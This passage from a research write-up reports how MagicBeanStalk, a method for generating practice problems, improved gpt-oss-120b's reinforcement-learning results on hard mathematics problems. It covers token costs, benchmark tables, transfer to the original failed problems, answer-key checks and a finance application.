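MagicBeanStalk produced at least one usable practice problem for 74.7% of about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times at 16K tokens. Direct variations did so for 43.8%.

Building the new problems for 64 of the original ones took an estimated 14.3 million tokens, or about 220,000 per original. That is roughly as many as 14 full attempts of 16K tokens each, and much of the total comes from expensive teacher models. Direct variation, with a slightly larger token budget, produced problems of suitable difficulty for 56 of the 64 originals, compared with 48 for MagicBeanStalk. But MagicBeanStalk did better when the problems also had to be new and use the same reasoning as the original, succeeding for 28 originals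 compared with 13 for direct variation.

The next table shows gpt-oss-120b's average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks after training with a 16K limit. The column headings give the limit used during testing.

| Training problems | 16K | 24K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 72.5% | 75.9% |
| Original problems with mixed results | 67.1% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Direct variations | 66.4% | 72.5% | 75.6% |
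| MagicBeanStalk | 69.6% | 73.5% | 77.4% |

MagicBeanStalk's gain shrinks from 8.3 points at a 16K limit to 1.5 at 32K, probably because much of what the model learned was how to finish within the limit. On 47 harder competition problems, however, the gain was still 10.9 points at 32K. The same training problems also raised the score of another model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, from 72.4% to 77.9% at 16K.

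Generated problems can have wrong answer keys, which would reward wrong answers. Three strong models checked the answers to 150 of the mathematics problems and unanimously rejected 8% of them. A majority of the models confirmed only 80%, though some of the other answers may have been correct but too hard for the models to verify.

### Whether the skill reaches the original tasks

Lu and colleagues went back to the roughly 1,250 problems that the model had failed eight times and gave each trained model eight new attempts at them.

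| Training problems | Solved at least once | Correct attempts | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 1.7% | 0 |
| Direct variations | 23.2% | 7.0% | 6 |
| MagicBeanStalk | 25.0% | 8.5% | 14 |

The first row shows how many problems the untrained model solves by trying again. Practice on MagicBeanStalk problems added another 15.5 percentage points, so some of the skill carried over, but three-quarters of the original problems remained unsolved. The elaborate construction did little better than direct variations here, although its advantage was clearer on new benchmarks. Because Lu and colleagues chose the problems using a 16K limit, some of the improvement may again come from shorter answers.

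Even partial transfer reduces the amount of ordinary sampling needed. Before practice, a trainer would need about 10.5 groups of eight to get one mixed group from these problems. After practice with MagicBeanStalk, it would need about 4.2, and GRPO could then train on the hard problems directly. Lu and colleagues did not test this second stage, or compare the whole process with using the same number of tokens for more attempts or longer answers.

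In finance, the same method expanded 340 expert-written questions into about 14,200 usable problems. Training on these raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 32.4% to 39.3% on one benchmark of financial questions and from 65.9% to 68.3% on another.

Each of these problems has a single answer. A new practice task for an agent also needs a working environment and a checker. A simpler version can also remove the part that made the original hard. For example, if the egg is always on the first countertop, an ALFWorld agent can practise heating it but won't learn to search.
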